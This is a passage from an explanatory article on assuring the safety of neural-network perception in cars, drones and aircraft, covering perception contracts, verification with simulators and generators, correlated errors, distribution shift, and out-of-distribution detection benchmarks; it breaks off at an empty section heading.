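About 2,000 people then took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant chose between "car" and "not car". Hu and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each change, showed each image to five people, and collected 80,000 answers in all for the main data set. Each change has two limits, one for accuracy and one for consistency, which means giving the same answer as for the original image. Each limit is the score at which people's performance drops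 significantly.

The experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and for some changes also CIFAR-10, whose images are tiny and look blurred. Three changes show how much the limits differ.

| Change | ImageNet, accuracy | ImageNet, consistency | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
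| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The limits remained stable when Hu and colleagues recalculated them from random subsets of the ImageNet results, but they don't transfer from one image collection to another, so a manufacturer would need a new experiment for its own cameras and roads. This is practical because the experiment takes people much less time than labelling a training set.

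Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. ResNet-50, a standard network, failed partly because there was too little evidence. It classified 99.53% of the original ImageNet pictures correctly and 99.08% of those with added noise, an estimated loss of 0.45 percentage points with a standard deviation of 0.61. With that much uncertainty, it could have passed only by scoring a full percentage point higher on the noisy pictures than on the originals, which would have put it above 100%. A requirement that allowed a small stated loss would be more useful. Some of the CIFAR-10 results were much worse, however. One network's accuracy fell from 99.36% to 91.33% under changes in contrast that people could tolerate, a larger loss than any reasonable requirement would allow.

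The method's limits on how degraded an image may be are defensible because they come from measurements of people, not from a developer's preference. The method specifies much less about the original images. In a small example in the paper, a network with an accuracy of one in three on both the original and the brightened images satisfies the accuracy requirement. The experiment also concerns a choice between two labels for a whole picture, which is easier than finding several half-hidden people in a street. Human sight is also an odd upper limit for a car, since lidar would clearly register a person on an unlit road where a driver may see nothing.

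### Specifications over a simulator's settings

In a simulator, the correct answer exists before the image does. An engineer sets the number of pedestrians, their positions and the weather, and the program draws the scene. Girard-Satabin and colleagues propose to write the specification over these settings. If s is a complete set of settings, g(s) is the image drawn from it, and p is the perception component, the requirement is:

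for every s, the distance between p(g(s)) and s is at most ε

The component must recover the settings from the image to within a tolerance. If the simulator puts a pedestrian 20 metres ahead and the tolerance is half a metre, any answer between 19.5 and 20.5 metres is acceptable. Developers can leave out settings that don't matter, such as decoration. Because the formula covers every possible s, a proof would apply to every image the simulator can draw, including those not yet drawn.

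A tolerance doesn't solve the problem of hidden objects. Suppose a lorry completely hides a pedestrian, who may be 10 or 20 metres away. The image is the same in both cases, so the component must give the same answer, and no answer is less than 5 metres from both distances. The specification therefore needs a rule about how visible a pedestrian must be, which "detect every pedestrian" left open. The simulator makes such a rule easy to apply because it can calculate how much of each person is in view.

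The published demonstration is very small. The "simulator" is a short script that places white dots on a black square, and the network must raise an alert if any dot is in the bottom half. Even a 9-by-9-pixel square allows 2⁸¹ pictures, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴, so a proof would cover far more cases than testing could. The abstract reports a successful verification, but the body of the paper leaves the experimental results to a later version. Girard-Satabin and colleagues also acknowledge that the task has an exact definition in terms of pixels, so it doesn't test the idea on the tasks that need it, which are those without such a definition.

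For a real driving simulator, a verifier would need a logical description of how the program draws a street, possibly with thousands or millions of variables. Even a perfect verifier would not solve the larger problem, which is that in a simulator, a pedestrian is whatever the graphics produce when someone adds one to the settings. A proof about simulated images supports a claim about real streets only if the simulated people resemble real ones in every way that affects the network's output, and Ryan and McDermid argue that nobody knows what those ways are.

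### Causal models of the scene and the system

A taxonomy lists conditions, while a causal model also describes how they affect each other and the sensors. Engineers draw the model as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In a structural causal model, each effect also has an equation or a probability.

A causal diagram for a pedestrian detector might have arrows from low sun to glare, from glare to poor contrast, and from poor contrast to a missed person. A dirty lens and fog also lead to poor contrast. Because these causes all act through contrast, the team should probably set a requirement for contrast itself and test a range of contrast levels. The requirement would then also cover causes nobody listed, such as smoke. The diagram can also help the team spot a misleading pattern in the data. If nearly all the night images come from one camera with a poor lens, a better lens may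 eliminate the detector's errors at night, and more night images from the same camera would not help.

*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) combines such diagrams with logical rules and probabilities in a form that a computer can check. It uses driving examples to trace hazards to their causes and derive safety requirements from them. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (Heyn, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses causal models to turn engineers' general knowledge into requirements for a machine-learning model and its data, and demonstrates the method on an industrial fault-detection system. A shared model would be useful in practice because, according to an article from the University of York, the people who write requirements, run simulations and design monitors often work from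 different assumptions.

Causal models are the most promising way to improve the assumptions in a contract, because they make predictions that can be proved wrong. If poor contrast caused a missed detection, restoring the contrast should restore the detection. But the last arrow, from the image to the network's output, represents the network itself, which nobody can describe with a short equation. The other arrows come largely from what engineers already know, so a team that had never thought of murals would have no arrow from a mural to a bus. The driving examples show that engineers can build these models and derive requirements from them, but nobody has yet shown that the requirements predict failures better than a good checklist does.

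### Landing on a known runway

Vision-based landing, in which a camera helps to guide an aircraft to a runway, falls between the collision-avoidance table and the pedestrian detector in how fully it can be specified. A runway doesn't move, and its corners have been surveyed. If engineers know the camera's position, direction and focal length, they can use geometry to calculate the correct location of each corner in the image.

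For a camera that points horizontally along the runway, a point Z metres ahead, X metres to the side and Y metres below appears at:

u = fX / Z, v = fY / Z

Here u and v are the distances in pixels from the centre of the image, and f is the focal length in pixels. Suppose f is 2,000, the runway is 45 metres wide and 2,500 metres long, and the aircraft is 2,000 metres from the near end, descending towards it at 3 degrees. The camera is then about 105 metres above the ground. These values determine where the runway should appear in the image, so no labeller has to judge what counts as a runway. The near end should be 45 pixels wide and 105 pixels below the centre, and the far end should be 20 pixels wide and 47 pixels below it.

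Three numbers for position and three for orientation describe every view of a given runway, and engineers can state a range for each. The task has a formally defined input space and a reference function over those six numbers. But the images remain open-ended, because those with the same six numbers can show dry asphalt at noon, snow with one ploughed strip, or wet tarmac that reflects the approach lights.

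Unlike a collision-avoidance table, the reference function can't replace the network in flight, because it needs the camera's position, which the network is meant to help find. If satellite navigation supplies the position, the function can be used to check the network's output, but then the landing depends on satellite navigation again.

Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) used this geometry to build LARD, an open data set for detecting runways during approach and landing. Most of its images are synthetic views, for which their generator calculates the runway corners automatically. The data set also includes frames from real landing footage, which they labelled by hand because the method cannot calculate the corners without precise camera data.

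Even good camera data contain some error. With the same focal length, an error of 0.1 degrees in the camera's recorded direction shifts every corner by about 3.5 pixels, which is a lot when the far end is only 20 pixels wide. Reference positions with that much error can't be used to test whether a system meets a specification of one-pixel accuracy.

*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) calculates limits on how far small changes to an image can reduce the overlap between a runway detector's box and the correct one. Overlap is usually measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the correct box is 45 pixels wide and the detector's box is the same size but 5 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 40/50, or 0.8. Because the detector's box is compared with the correct one, a proof that the overlap stays above a chosen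 value concerns correctness, whereas ordinary local robustness concerns only consistency. The proof still covers only small changes to the chosen images.

Geometry also doesn't cover the whole operational requirement. A closed runway has the same corners as an open one, so a detector that outlines it perfectly could still guide an aircraft toward construction vehicles. Engineers can specify a perception task's correct output almost completely when the object is fixed and surveyed, as a runway is. Pedestrians are neither fixed nor surveyed, so engineers lose most of this advantage on a street.

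### A test that could settle the question

The views differ partly in their predictions, which an experiment could test. Before any field trial, a team would publish its specification for a pedestrian detector, including the conditions it considers difficult and the failure rate it expects in each. A second team, with no access to the first team's data, would then record ordinary driving in places the first team had not used. It would locate the pedestrians using other evidence, such as lidar and slow human review, and compare the detector's misses with the predictions.

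Suppose the specification marks 5% of scenes as difficult, and the second team finds 1,000 misses. If 800 of them are in the marked scenes, the specification identifies most of what makes the task hard. If only 50 are, it is no better than marking scenes at random. Reviewers should also check the miss rate within each category. If the specification gives the right rate for rain in one city but is wrong by a factor of three in the next, it probably omits a cause. They should also look for harmful errors that break no written requirement, since these would show that the guarantee is incomplete even where the detector satisfies it.

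Hu and colleagues' check on subsets of their own data is a small step towards such a trial, but all the images came from one collection. Repeated success on independent field data would give supporters of learning assurance good reason to think that developers can meet a perception specification. If new trials kept revealing failures that the specification had not predicted, Bloomfield and Rushby would have the stronger case for trusting the component as little as possible.

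## What happens when perception feeds a formally specified function?

A perception component often passes only a few numbers to the rest of the system. Suppose a neural network on a drone uses images from a single camera to estimate the position of another aircraft, the intruder. The estimate goes to an ACAS X-type collision avoidance function, which engineers have checked at every grid point of its table. Engineers disagree about how much that check is worth when the function's input comes from a camera. All the numbers for this drone are illustrative.

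### Dividing the argument

Engineers can analyse such a system one component at a time through assume-guarantee reasoning. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) describes its simplest form. Engineers choose a condition, A, on the data passed from the first component to the second. To establish that the whole system is safe, they show separately that the first component's output always satisfies A and that the second component keeps the system safe whenever A holds.

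Păsăreanu and her co-authors give the example of a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light is red. Engineers can prove that the car stops in time whenever the network classifies the light as red. They must also show that the network does so whenever the light is red, which is much harder. Păsăreanu and her co-authors propose proving this only in small regions around known images, and adding a run-time guard for images outside those regions. They note that testing can replace a component's proof but gives only empirical guarantees.

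For the drone, A might require the estimated range to be within 100 metres of the true range. Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares such a bound to a speedometer that is never wrong by more than 5 miles an hour. A driver can avoid speeding by keeping the needle 5 miles an hour below the speed limit, but only if the speedometer's error never exceeds that amount.

If the avoidance function is safe whenever A holds, the drone can fail only in encounters where an estimate violates A, setting aside faults elsewhere, such as in the engines. Suppose this happens in one encounter in 1,000, and an unproved function would fail in one encounter in a million. The proof then lowers the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.1001% to 0.1%. Making the camera ten times more reliable would lower the limit to about 0.01%, with or without the proof.

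This supports the dependability view that a proof adds little to a system's reliability while perception is much less reliable than the proven part. But engineers can also use the proof to determine how much camera error is acceptable. Without it, they could measure an error of 60 metres but not be able to tell whether it mattered.

### A range error of one pixel

A single camera can estimate range from apparent size, by the same geometry as for a runway. If the camera's focal length is 2,000 pixels, an intruder with a 10-metre wingspan is 2,000 × 10 / 1,080, or 18.5, pixels wide at 1,080 metres. If the network's bounding box is one pixel too narrow, the estimated range is about 1,140 metres.

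Suppose the ranges in the table are 200 metres apart and the function rounds to the nearest one. The true range rounds to 1,000 metres, where the table's advisory is "turn left", but the estimate rounds to 1,200 metres, where the advisory is "clear of conflict". The function gives the correct advisory for its input, so checking the function alone would never reveal the problem. An exhaustive check of the grid effectively assumes an error limit of zero, which no camera can meet.

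At a range of 2,000 metres, the same one-pixel error produces a distance error of more than 220 metres, so a sensible limit would vary with the intruder's true position. The calculation also assumes a wingspan of 10 metres. An intruder with an 8-metre wingspan at 1,080 metres would appear to be 1,350 metres away, even if the network measured its width perfectly.

Engineers can make the function tolerate errors by having it consider every table entry that could apply. If the estimated range is 1,140 metres and the error is at most 100 metres, the true range is between 1,040 and 1,240 metres, so the drone could choose "turn left" as the more cautious of the two advisories. Errors in bearing are harder to handle. If the intruder is almost straight ahead, one entry may be "turn left" and its neighbour "turn right", and neither is obviously more cautious. Engineers then have to show that one turn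 is safe in both cases or find a more accurate sensor.

### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois developed perception contracts to set such limits. A contract gives, for each true state of the system, the set of estimates that the perception component may return. "Correctness" requires the system to stay safe whichever of those estimates it receives, and "conformance" requires the real component to return only estimates from the set.

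In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) set limits on perception error based on how much error the system can tolerate and remain safe. A car in the middle of its lane can tolerate a larger error than one at the edge. Engineers can use existing tools to prove correctness, which means that the system is safe if perception stays within the limits. Astorga and colleagues accept that nobody can prove conformance, which means that perception does stay within the limits, because it is a requirement over images, so conformance remains an assumption supported only by testing.

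Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, applied the method to a simulated aircraft landing by camera, starting 2.3 kilometres from touchdown:

1. They sampled aircraft states under different lighting, ran the real perception software on the simulated images, and fitted a formula for the typical estimate and the spread around it.
2. They calculated every path the aircraft could take if the software returned any estimate within that spread.
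3. If a path could leave the safe corridor, they divided the starting positions into smaller groups, removed the lighting conditions with the largest errors, and repeated the process.

After 12 rounds, the proof succeeded for the remaining lighting conditions. Some of the excluded conditions were not obvious. Sun at a certain angle hid the runway markings with glare in normal surrounding light, but helped in dim light. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, by Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), develops this use of contracts to find the operating design domain in which a system remains stable.

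Li, Yang and their colleagues also studied a drone flying through a series of gates in a simulated copy of their laboratory.

| | Aircraft landing | Drone flying through gates |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates within the contract, fitting data | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Estimates within the contract, simulated flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe flights in the accepted conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe flights in the excluded conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

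The flights suggest that the method separates good conditions from bad ones. However, the safety proof requires every estimate to be within the contract, and about one in 13 estimates in the landing data was not. The evidence that the real software is safe therefore comes partly from the simulated flights. By the zero-failure rule, 30 safe landings support only a claim that fewer than about one in ten would fail. The contract may also be stricter than necessary, since the aircraft landed safely despite an average of about 14 estimates outside it per flight.

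*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* uses the contract in reverse. During driving, a second network takes each estimate and infers a set of true states that could have produced it, and the car acts on the riskiest. The researchers simulated a car following another in 54 combinations of road, weather and control software. With exact positions, all 54 runs were safe. With camera networks supplying the positions, 45 were unsafe, including every run in the five settings with fog and rain, which the researchers made deliberately severe. Each combination used the same control software in both tests, so the safe runs with exact positions were little evidence of safety in bad weather.

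The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe runs safe and lengthened them by an average of only 2.8%. In the other 12, the true state was sometimes outside the inferred set. In a separate test on new data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The method also requires that any action safe in a riskier state be safe in a less risky one. This condition is reasonable for braking behind a car, but not for the drone's choice between left and right.

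### A table of errors in place of the camera

A contract divides estimates into acceptable and unacceptable ones, but engineers can also model how often each error occurs. TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system, estimates how far an aircraft is from a taxiway's centre line and which way it is pointing. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities.

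The study grouped distances into five classes and directions into three, ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images, and counted how often it gave each estimate for each true class. When the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet was right 67.5% of the time. When it was pointing to one particular side, TaxiNet was right 51.6% of the time and reported the opposite side 10.7% of the time.

With this table and simple models of the controller and the aircraft, a program could calculate the probability that the aircraft would move more than 8 metres from the centre line, or turn more than 35 degrees away from it, within a given number of steps. The calculation took less than a tenth of a second even for 30 steps. When it also accounted for the uncertainty from having a limited number of images, it could not get beyond four steps within two hours.

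This approach suits networks that are often wrong, because a single bad estimate does not invalidate the result. Only testing supports the assumption that the table remains accurate in use. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the mix of images stays fixed and that the test images are independent samples from it. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives separate tables for TaxiNet in bright and dark conditions. For one combination of position and direction, the network was right on 964 bright images and chose a particular wrong answer on 44. In the dark, it was right on 499 and chose the same wrong answer on 621, so a probability calculated from the bright table would be badly misleading at night.

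### Images from a generator

A third approach keeps the network in the proof and replaces the camera with a second network that produces images. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes this approach as the state of the art.

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues trained a generator on 10,000 flight-simulator images of a runway, reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's position and direction, plus two numbers for variations such as where the centre-line dashes appear. Joining the generator to the control network makes one network with four inputs instead of 128, which is few enough for existing verifiers to handle.

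Katz and colleagues divided the positions and directions into 16,384 cells and calculated the range of steering commands possible in each. They then used the kind of closed-loop proof that works for collision avoidance with exact inputs. The aircraft was certain to stay on the runway unless it started near the edge while pointing outwards, or at too sharp an angle. If it started anywhere on the runway within 10 degrees of straight ahead, it settled near the centre within 16 seconds.

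The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. Only testing supports the assumption that these include close matches to the images a real camera would record. Katz and colleagues tested this by measuring the distance from each training image to the nearest generated one. But all the training images came from one 200-metre stretch of runway, so the test could not show whether the generator covered snow or another airport. Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work.

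A generator for the drone would have to draw different aircraft against clouds, hills and cities, which would probably require far more than two extra numbers. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) avoids a learned generator by describing image changes geometrically. This makes the assumption easier to inspect, but somebody still has to show that the description covers the changes that matter.

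### Ten misses in a row

Suppose the drone's network misses the intruder in 1% of frames, and the warning comes too late if it misses ten frames in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing ten given frames is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If they are fully correlated, the network misses either all ten frames or none, and the probability is 1%.

Most cases are somewhere in between. If q is the probability that the network misses a frame after missing the one before, the probability of ten misses is 0.01 × q⁹:

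| Probability of another miss after a miss | Probability of missing all ten frames |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 50% | about 0.002% |
| 90% | about 0.4% |
| 100% (fully correlated) | 1% |

A test that counts individual frames would give the same miss rate, 1%, for every row. An intruder in front of a dark hillside will probably still be in front of it a tenth of a second later, so the lower rows are more realistic than the first.

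The TaxiNet study similarly assumes that rejections are independent. Păsăreanu and colleagues added a guard that rejects images the network is likely to get wrong. It rejected 17.9% of the test images, and accuracy on the rest was higher. In their model, the aircraft takes another image after each rejection and aborts after ten in a row. If rejections are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But if low sun caused the first rejection, it would probably cause the next nine too, and the true probability of ten in a row could be much closer to 17.9%.

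Too many aborts would mainly be a nuisance. A more serious problem is that the model also draws each step's position error independently of the last. Errors to the left and right then partly cancel out, whereas the same error repeated for several seconds could steer the aircraft off the taxiway.

Proofs that allow for the worst case at every step handle this better. A perception contract covers any sequence of estimates within its limits, even if every error is in the same direction. But the timing of estimates outside the limits still matters. A landing might succeed despite 14 bad estimates spread over the whole approach, but fail if all 14 came just before touchdown.

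Engineers should therefore record how long errors last and count encounters instead of frames. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one encounter in 10,000 includes ten misses in a row, they would need about 30,000 independent encounters without such a run of misses. A second sensor would help only if it could detect the intruder while the first was missing it.

### When no estimate arrives

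The avoidance table has no entry for "position unknown". If the drone has already detected the intruder, it can predict the position from the last estimate, but the uncertainty grows. Suppose the last estimate was 1,300 metres, give or take 100, and the aircraft are closing at between 80 and 120 metres a second. Three seconds later, the range could be anywhere from 840 to 1,160 metres. That interval covers three table entries instead of two, so the function must return an advisory that is safe for all three.

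The drone also needs a rule for when to stop predicting. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that a system could slow down or alert an operator after repeated failures. A drone might leave the area or land, but engineers have to show that either action is safe with an intruder somewhere nearby.

If the network never detects the intruder, there is no estimate to predict from, and the output is the same as for an empty sky. A limit on position error does not cover this case. The landing and taxiing studies largely avoid the problem because the aircraft always has a runway or taxiway in front of it. The drone needs a separate detection requirement, and it is again difficult to specify which objects the network must find and how visible they must be.

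The drone's safety case would need evidence for requirements like these:

| Subject | Illustrative requirement | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Error limits | Estimated range within 100 metres of the true range for intruders up to 1,300 metres away | Compare estimates with satellite positions recorded by both aircraft |
| Persistence of errors | Ten misses in a row in fewer than one encounter in 10,000 | Record the longest gap in each encounter |
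| Loss of an estimate | A safe response within three seconds of losing a known intruder | Cut off the camera data at different points in simulations and flights |
| Missed intruders | Detection of at least 99.9% of intruders before they come within 1,300 metres | Fly planned encounters against varied backgrounds |

### Whether the limits hold in new conditions

Li, Yang and their colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are meaningful only if conditions in use follow the same distribution as the samples used to fit the contract. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) say that earlier work had not investigated what happens to such contracts when that distribution changes, and they propose a check.

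One method first measures a system's error rates in the original conditions and gives each rate a range. It then calculates the lowest probability of safe operation for any rates within those ranges. Finally, it uses data from the new environment to estimate the probability that the true error rates there are within the same ranges. The result is a confidence level and a minimum probability of safe operation, such as 90% confidence that the system operates safely at least 99% of the time.

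Suppose the original range for the drone's rate of missed intruders is 0 to 2%. If the drone misses 4 intruders in 400 independent encounters in a new region, an assessor who started with no view about the rate could be about 90% confident that the rate there is within the range. With 12 misses, the assessor could be only about 6% confident.

Peper and colleagues report that their check reliably distinguished familiar conditions from changed ones in a synthetic navigation task and in a simulation of a car that uses images to climb a hill. Both tasks are much simpler than finding aircraft in the sky. The check also requires data from each new environment, so it can show whether a contract still holds there but cannot predict whether it will.

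Engineers could test the contract's predictions with a field trial in new places, as they could for a pedestrian specification. They would freeze the drone's contract and fly the drone against cooperating aircraft in regions and seasons not used to fit it, while keeping light and visibility within the contract's stated ranges. They would then compare the number of violations and the length of the gaps with the predictions. Agreement in several such places would be good evidence that the contract holds beyond the conditions in which they fitted it. If the results disagreed, they could rely on the contract only where they had measured it.

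## Does the evidence survive when inputs change over time?

Conditions can change around a system even if it stays in one place, and developers can change the system itself. Whether the earlier evidence still applies depends on what has changed.

Familiar inputs can become more or less common. Driverless cars occasionally meet a dark traffic light, but in December 2025 a power failure in San Francisco put out so many that Waymo's robotaxis froze and blocked other cars (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). Unfamiliar inputs can also appear, such as a city's first delivery robots when the training images contain none. The correct response to an input can change too. If a city bans right turns on red, a car must respond differently to the same image of a red light. Finally, the model can change, for instance when developers retrain a detector on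 new images.

| What changes | Network checked against a full table | Pedestrian detector tested on a sample |
|---|---|---|
| Proportions of familiar inputs | Every advisory still matches the table | The error rate may rise or fall |
| Unfamiliar inputs | A range check catches values outside the limits | A monitor catches some and misses others |
| Correct response | The copy is still faithful, but the table may be wrong | Old labels and test scores may be wrong |
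| Model | A new sweep restores the guarantee | The test results describe the old model |

### Guarantees and averages

Let E be the set of inputs on which a network errs. Its error rate is the probability that an input falls in E, which is P(E) under the test conditions and Q(E) under the new ones. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of inputs A:

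TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|

Since E is one of those sets, the new error rate has an upper limit:

Q(E) ≤ P(E) + TV(P, Q)

If the measured error rate is 0.0001 and the distance is 0.01, the limit is 0.0101, about a hundred times the measured rate. A distance of 0.01 means that 1% of the probability has moved from some inputs to others. The error rate reaches the limit only if all of that 1% moves from inputs the network gets right to inputs it gets wrong. If the network instead errs on 2% of the inputs that have become more common, and almost never on those they replaced, the new rate is about 0.0003.

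If a guarantee covers every input in a domain, E contains nothing from that domain, so the error rate there is zero however often each input occurs. If 0.1% of inputs fall outside the domain, the overall error rate is at most 0.1%, and a range check can detect those inputs.

The limit is hard to use for images because engineers cannot measure the distance. Two sets of photographs of the same street almost never share an identical image, so a direct comparison gives the maximum distance, 1, even if nothing has changed. Engineers can compare summaries such as the weather and the time of day, but a summary can hide differences and cannot create them, so it gives a lower bound on the distance rather than the upper bound that a safety claim needs. In the earlier example, the share of people whose clothes blend into the background rose from 5% to 25%, so the true distance was at least 0.2, but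 a comparison of weather and road types would have found no difference.

The formula also assumes that the correct response to each input stays the same. If a city bans right turns on red, the distribution of images may not change, but a car that still makes those turns is now breaking the law.

### A faithful copy of an outdated table

The same problem affects a collision-avoidance network that engineers have checked at every grid point. Suppose the table assumes that a drone can turn at 3 degrees a second, but the operator later fits a heavier battery that limits it to 2. At 200 feet a second, the original drone moves about 512 feet sideways in the first ten seconds of a turn, while the heavier one moves about 346 feet. Avoiding a near mid-air collision with an intruder approaching head-on requires 500 feet of horizontal separation, so the heavier drone can no longer turn far enough in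 that time.

The turn rate is an assumption behind the table, not an input to the network, so neither the range check nor a new sweep would reveal the problem. Changes in traffic can cause the same problem if the encounter model used in the simulations no longer describes how aircraft meet. Engineers have to list such assumptions and monitor each one separately.

### Static and continuing learning

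The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned AI", which is static in use, from "learning AI", which keeps changing in its operating environment. Developers can assure a learned system before it enters service if they consider the conditions it will meet over its whole life. They may record data in service and train an improved version, but each new version must go through safety assurance, which limits how often they can release one.

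A system that keeps learning has no finished version to assess. The FAA says assurance would have to cover the learning process, and treats this as a research topic. It suggests such systems might need new regulations, for example on active monitoring or recurrent certification.

The difficulty of renewing the evidence after a system changes depends on the task. A computer could recheck all of a small collision-avoidance table after every adjustment, although there is no reason to keep training a network that copies a fixed table. A pedestrian detector that changed every night would need a new test after each change, with new images if it had been trained on its failures in the previous test.

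### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A range check on the three HCAS inputs needs six comparisons. If the sensors are accurate, it detects every value outside the stated limits, such as a distance of 60,000 feet when the limit is 56,000, and raises no false alarms.

Pixel values always stay within their range, so an image monitor needs another way to define an unfamiliar input. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitors that check the ODD, monitors that look for inputs unlike the training data (out-of-distribution, or OOD, detection), and monitors that look for inputs on which a particular model will fail. Unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to error, since a runway detector might find a runway under unfamiliar snow and miss one on a clear day.

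Most out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors calculate a score for each image and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The simplest score is the probability the classifier gives its top class. If no class gets more than, say, 60%, the image may be unfamiliar. But networks often give a class high probability even when the image is unlike anything in their training data.

The energy score uses information that is lost when a network's raw scores are converted to percentages. Suppose a network gives an image raw scores of 10, 2 and 1 for three classes. The conversion gives the first class 99.95%. Raw scores of 1, −7 and −8 for a second image produce the same percentages, because the conversion depends only on the differences between scores. The energy method takes the logarithm of the sum of the scores' exponentials, which is about 10 for the first image and 1 for the second. A low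 value suggests that the image does not strongly resemble any class, so the method would flag the second image.

Other methods use the network's features, the intermediate numbers it computes before giving an answer. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features are from the average for the nearest class, relative to their usual spread. A feature that is 3 above average is unusual if it normally varies by 1, but not if it normally varies by 6. Box methods record the lowest and highest value of each feature in training and flag values outside that range. This is another range check, but the limits come from a sample of images, and nothing guarantees that the network's answers are correct within them.

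An autoencoder is a second network that works directly on the image. It learns to compress and rebuild training images. It usually rebuilds familiar images well, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unfamiliar.

### Limits on what a detector can learn

Developers have plenty of familiar images but cannot collect the unfamiliar ones in advance. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied when an algorithm can still learn to tell the two apart. They call the task learnable if a single algorithm, trained only on familiar data, gets ever closer to the best available detector as the data grow. The algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs in a stated set.

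They proved that no algorithm can do this for all possibilities. One obstacle is overlap, where familiar and unfamiliar objects can produce the same image. For example, a grey shape in fog could be either a familiar van or an unfamiliar machine. The best verdict depends on how often each produces that shape, but the training data contain no information about the machine. The task can be impossible even without overlap, because any finite set of images leaves gaps, and an image in a gap could be either an unfamiliar one or a familiar one that nobody has collected yet.

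*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proved that a system can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs if a known minimum distance separates them from familiar ones. If the familiar inputs also fit within a region of known size, developers can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Otherwise the number depends on a distribution they don't know.

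Fang and colleagues also proved that for fully connected networks, a basic type of neural network, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, although the number of possible images is astronomically large. The theorem describes what happens as the amount of data grows without limit, so it gives no assurance about any data set a carmaker could collect.

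These results show that a guarantee for a detector has to include an assumption about images nobody has seen, so the safety case needs evidence for that assumption. Real streets may be much easier than the worst case in a proof, so detectors may still work there.

### Benchmark results

Benchmarks usually report FPR95, the rate of one kind of error when the other is fixed at 5%. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), for example, sets the threshold so that a detector catches at least 95% of anomalies, then counts the false alarms on normal data. Other benchmarks let the detector raise false alarms on 5% of familiar images and count the unfamiliar ones it misses. An FPR95 of 60% can therefore mean that a detector raises false alarms on 60% of normal inputs or that it misses 60% of anomalies, and either would be a serious weakness in a car.

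The first two rows of the table come from *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026). *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) and *TINS* (2026) present newer methods that use models trained on both images and text. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its unfamiliar images from the validation set of ImageNet, the standard photograph collection. "Near" images resemble the familiar ones, unlike "far" images.

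| Method | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Second error rate when the first is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest percentage | ImageNet | Far, average of three sets | 51.45% |
| Energy score | ImageNet | Far, average of three sets | 38.39% |
| *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* | ImageNet | Near, one set | 60.90% |
| *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* | ImageNet | Far, one set | 18.17% |
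| *TINS* | CIFAR-100 | Near | 33.44% |
| *TINS* | CIFAR-100 | Far | 2.90% |
| Best result in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* | ImageNet | Images from its own validation set | 64.4% |

Detectors are improving quickly on some tests. On CIFAR-100, the earlier method that *TINS* uses for comparison scored 62.54% on near images and 20.02% on far ones. But a good result on one data set doesn't reliably predict the result on another. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, the model that did best on other data sets had an average error rate of 21.2% on them and 65.0% on the new benchmark. The test sets also have faults. Using cleaned versions of 11 popular ones lowered the average error rate from 22.6% to 12.2%, so almost half of the apparent errors may have come from the test images.

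Even the lowest false-alarm rate in the table would cause problems if a car reacted to single images. Suppose one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of those but raises false alarms on 2.9% of the rest. In a million images, it would raise 95 correct alarms and about 29,000 false ones. These benchmarks also use photographs with one label each. Dario and colleagues point out that far fewer methods exist for locating several objects in a scene.

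### Detecting a lasting change

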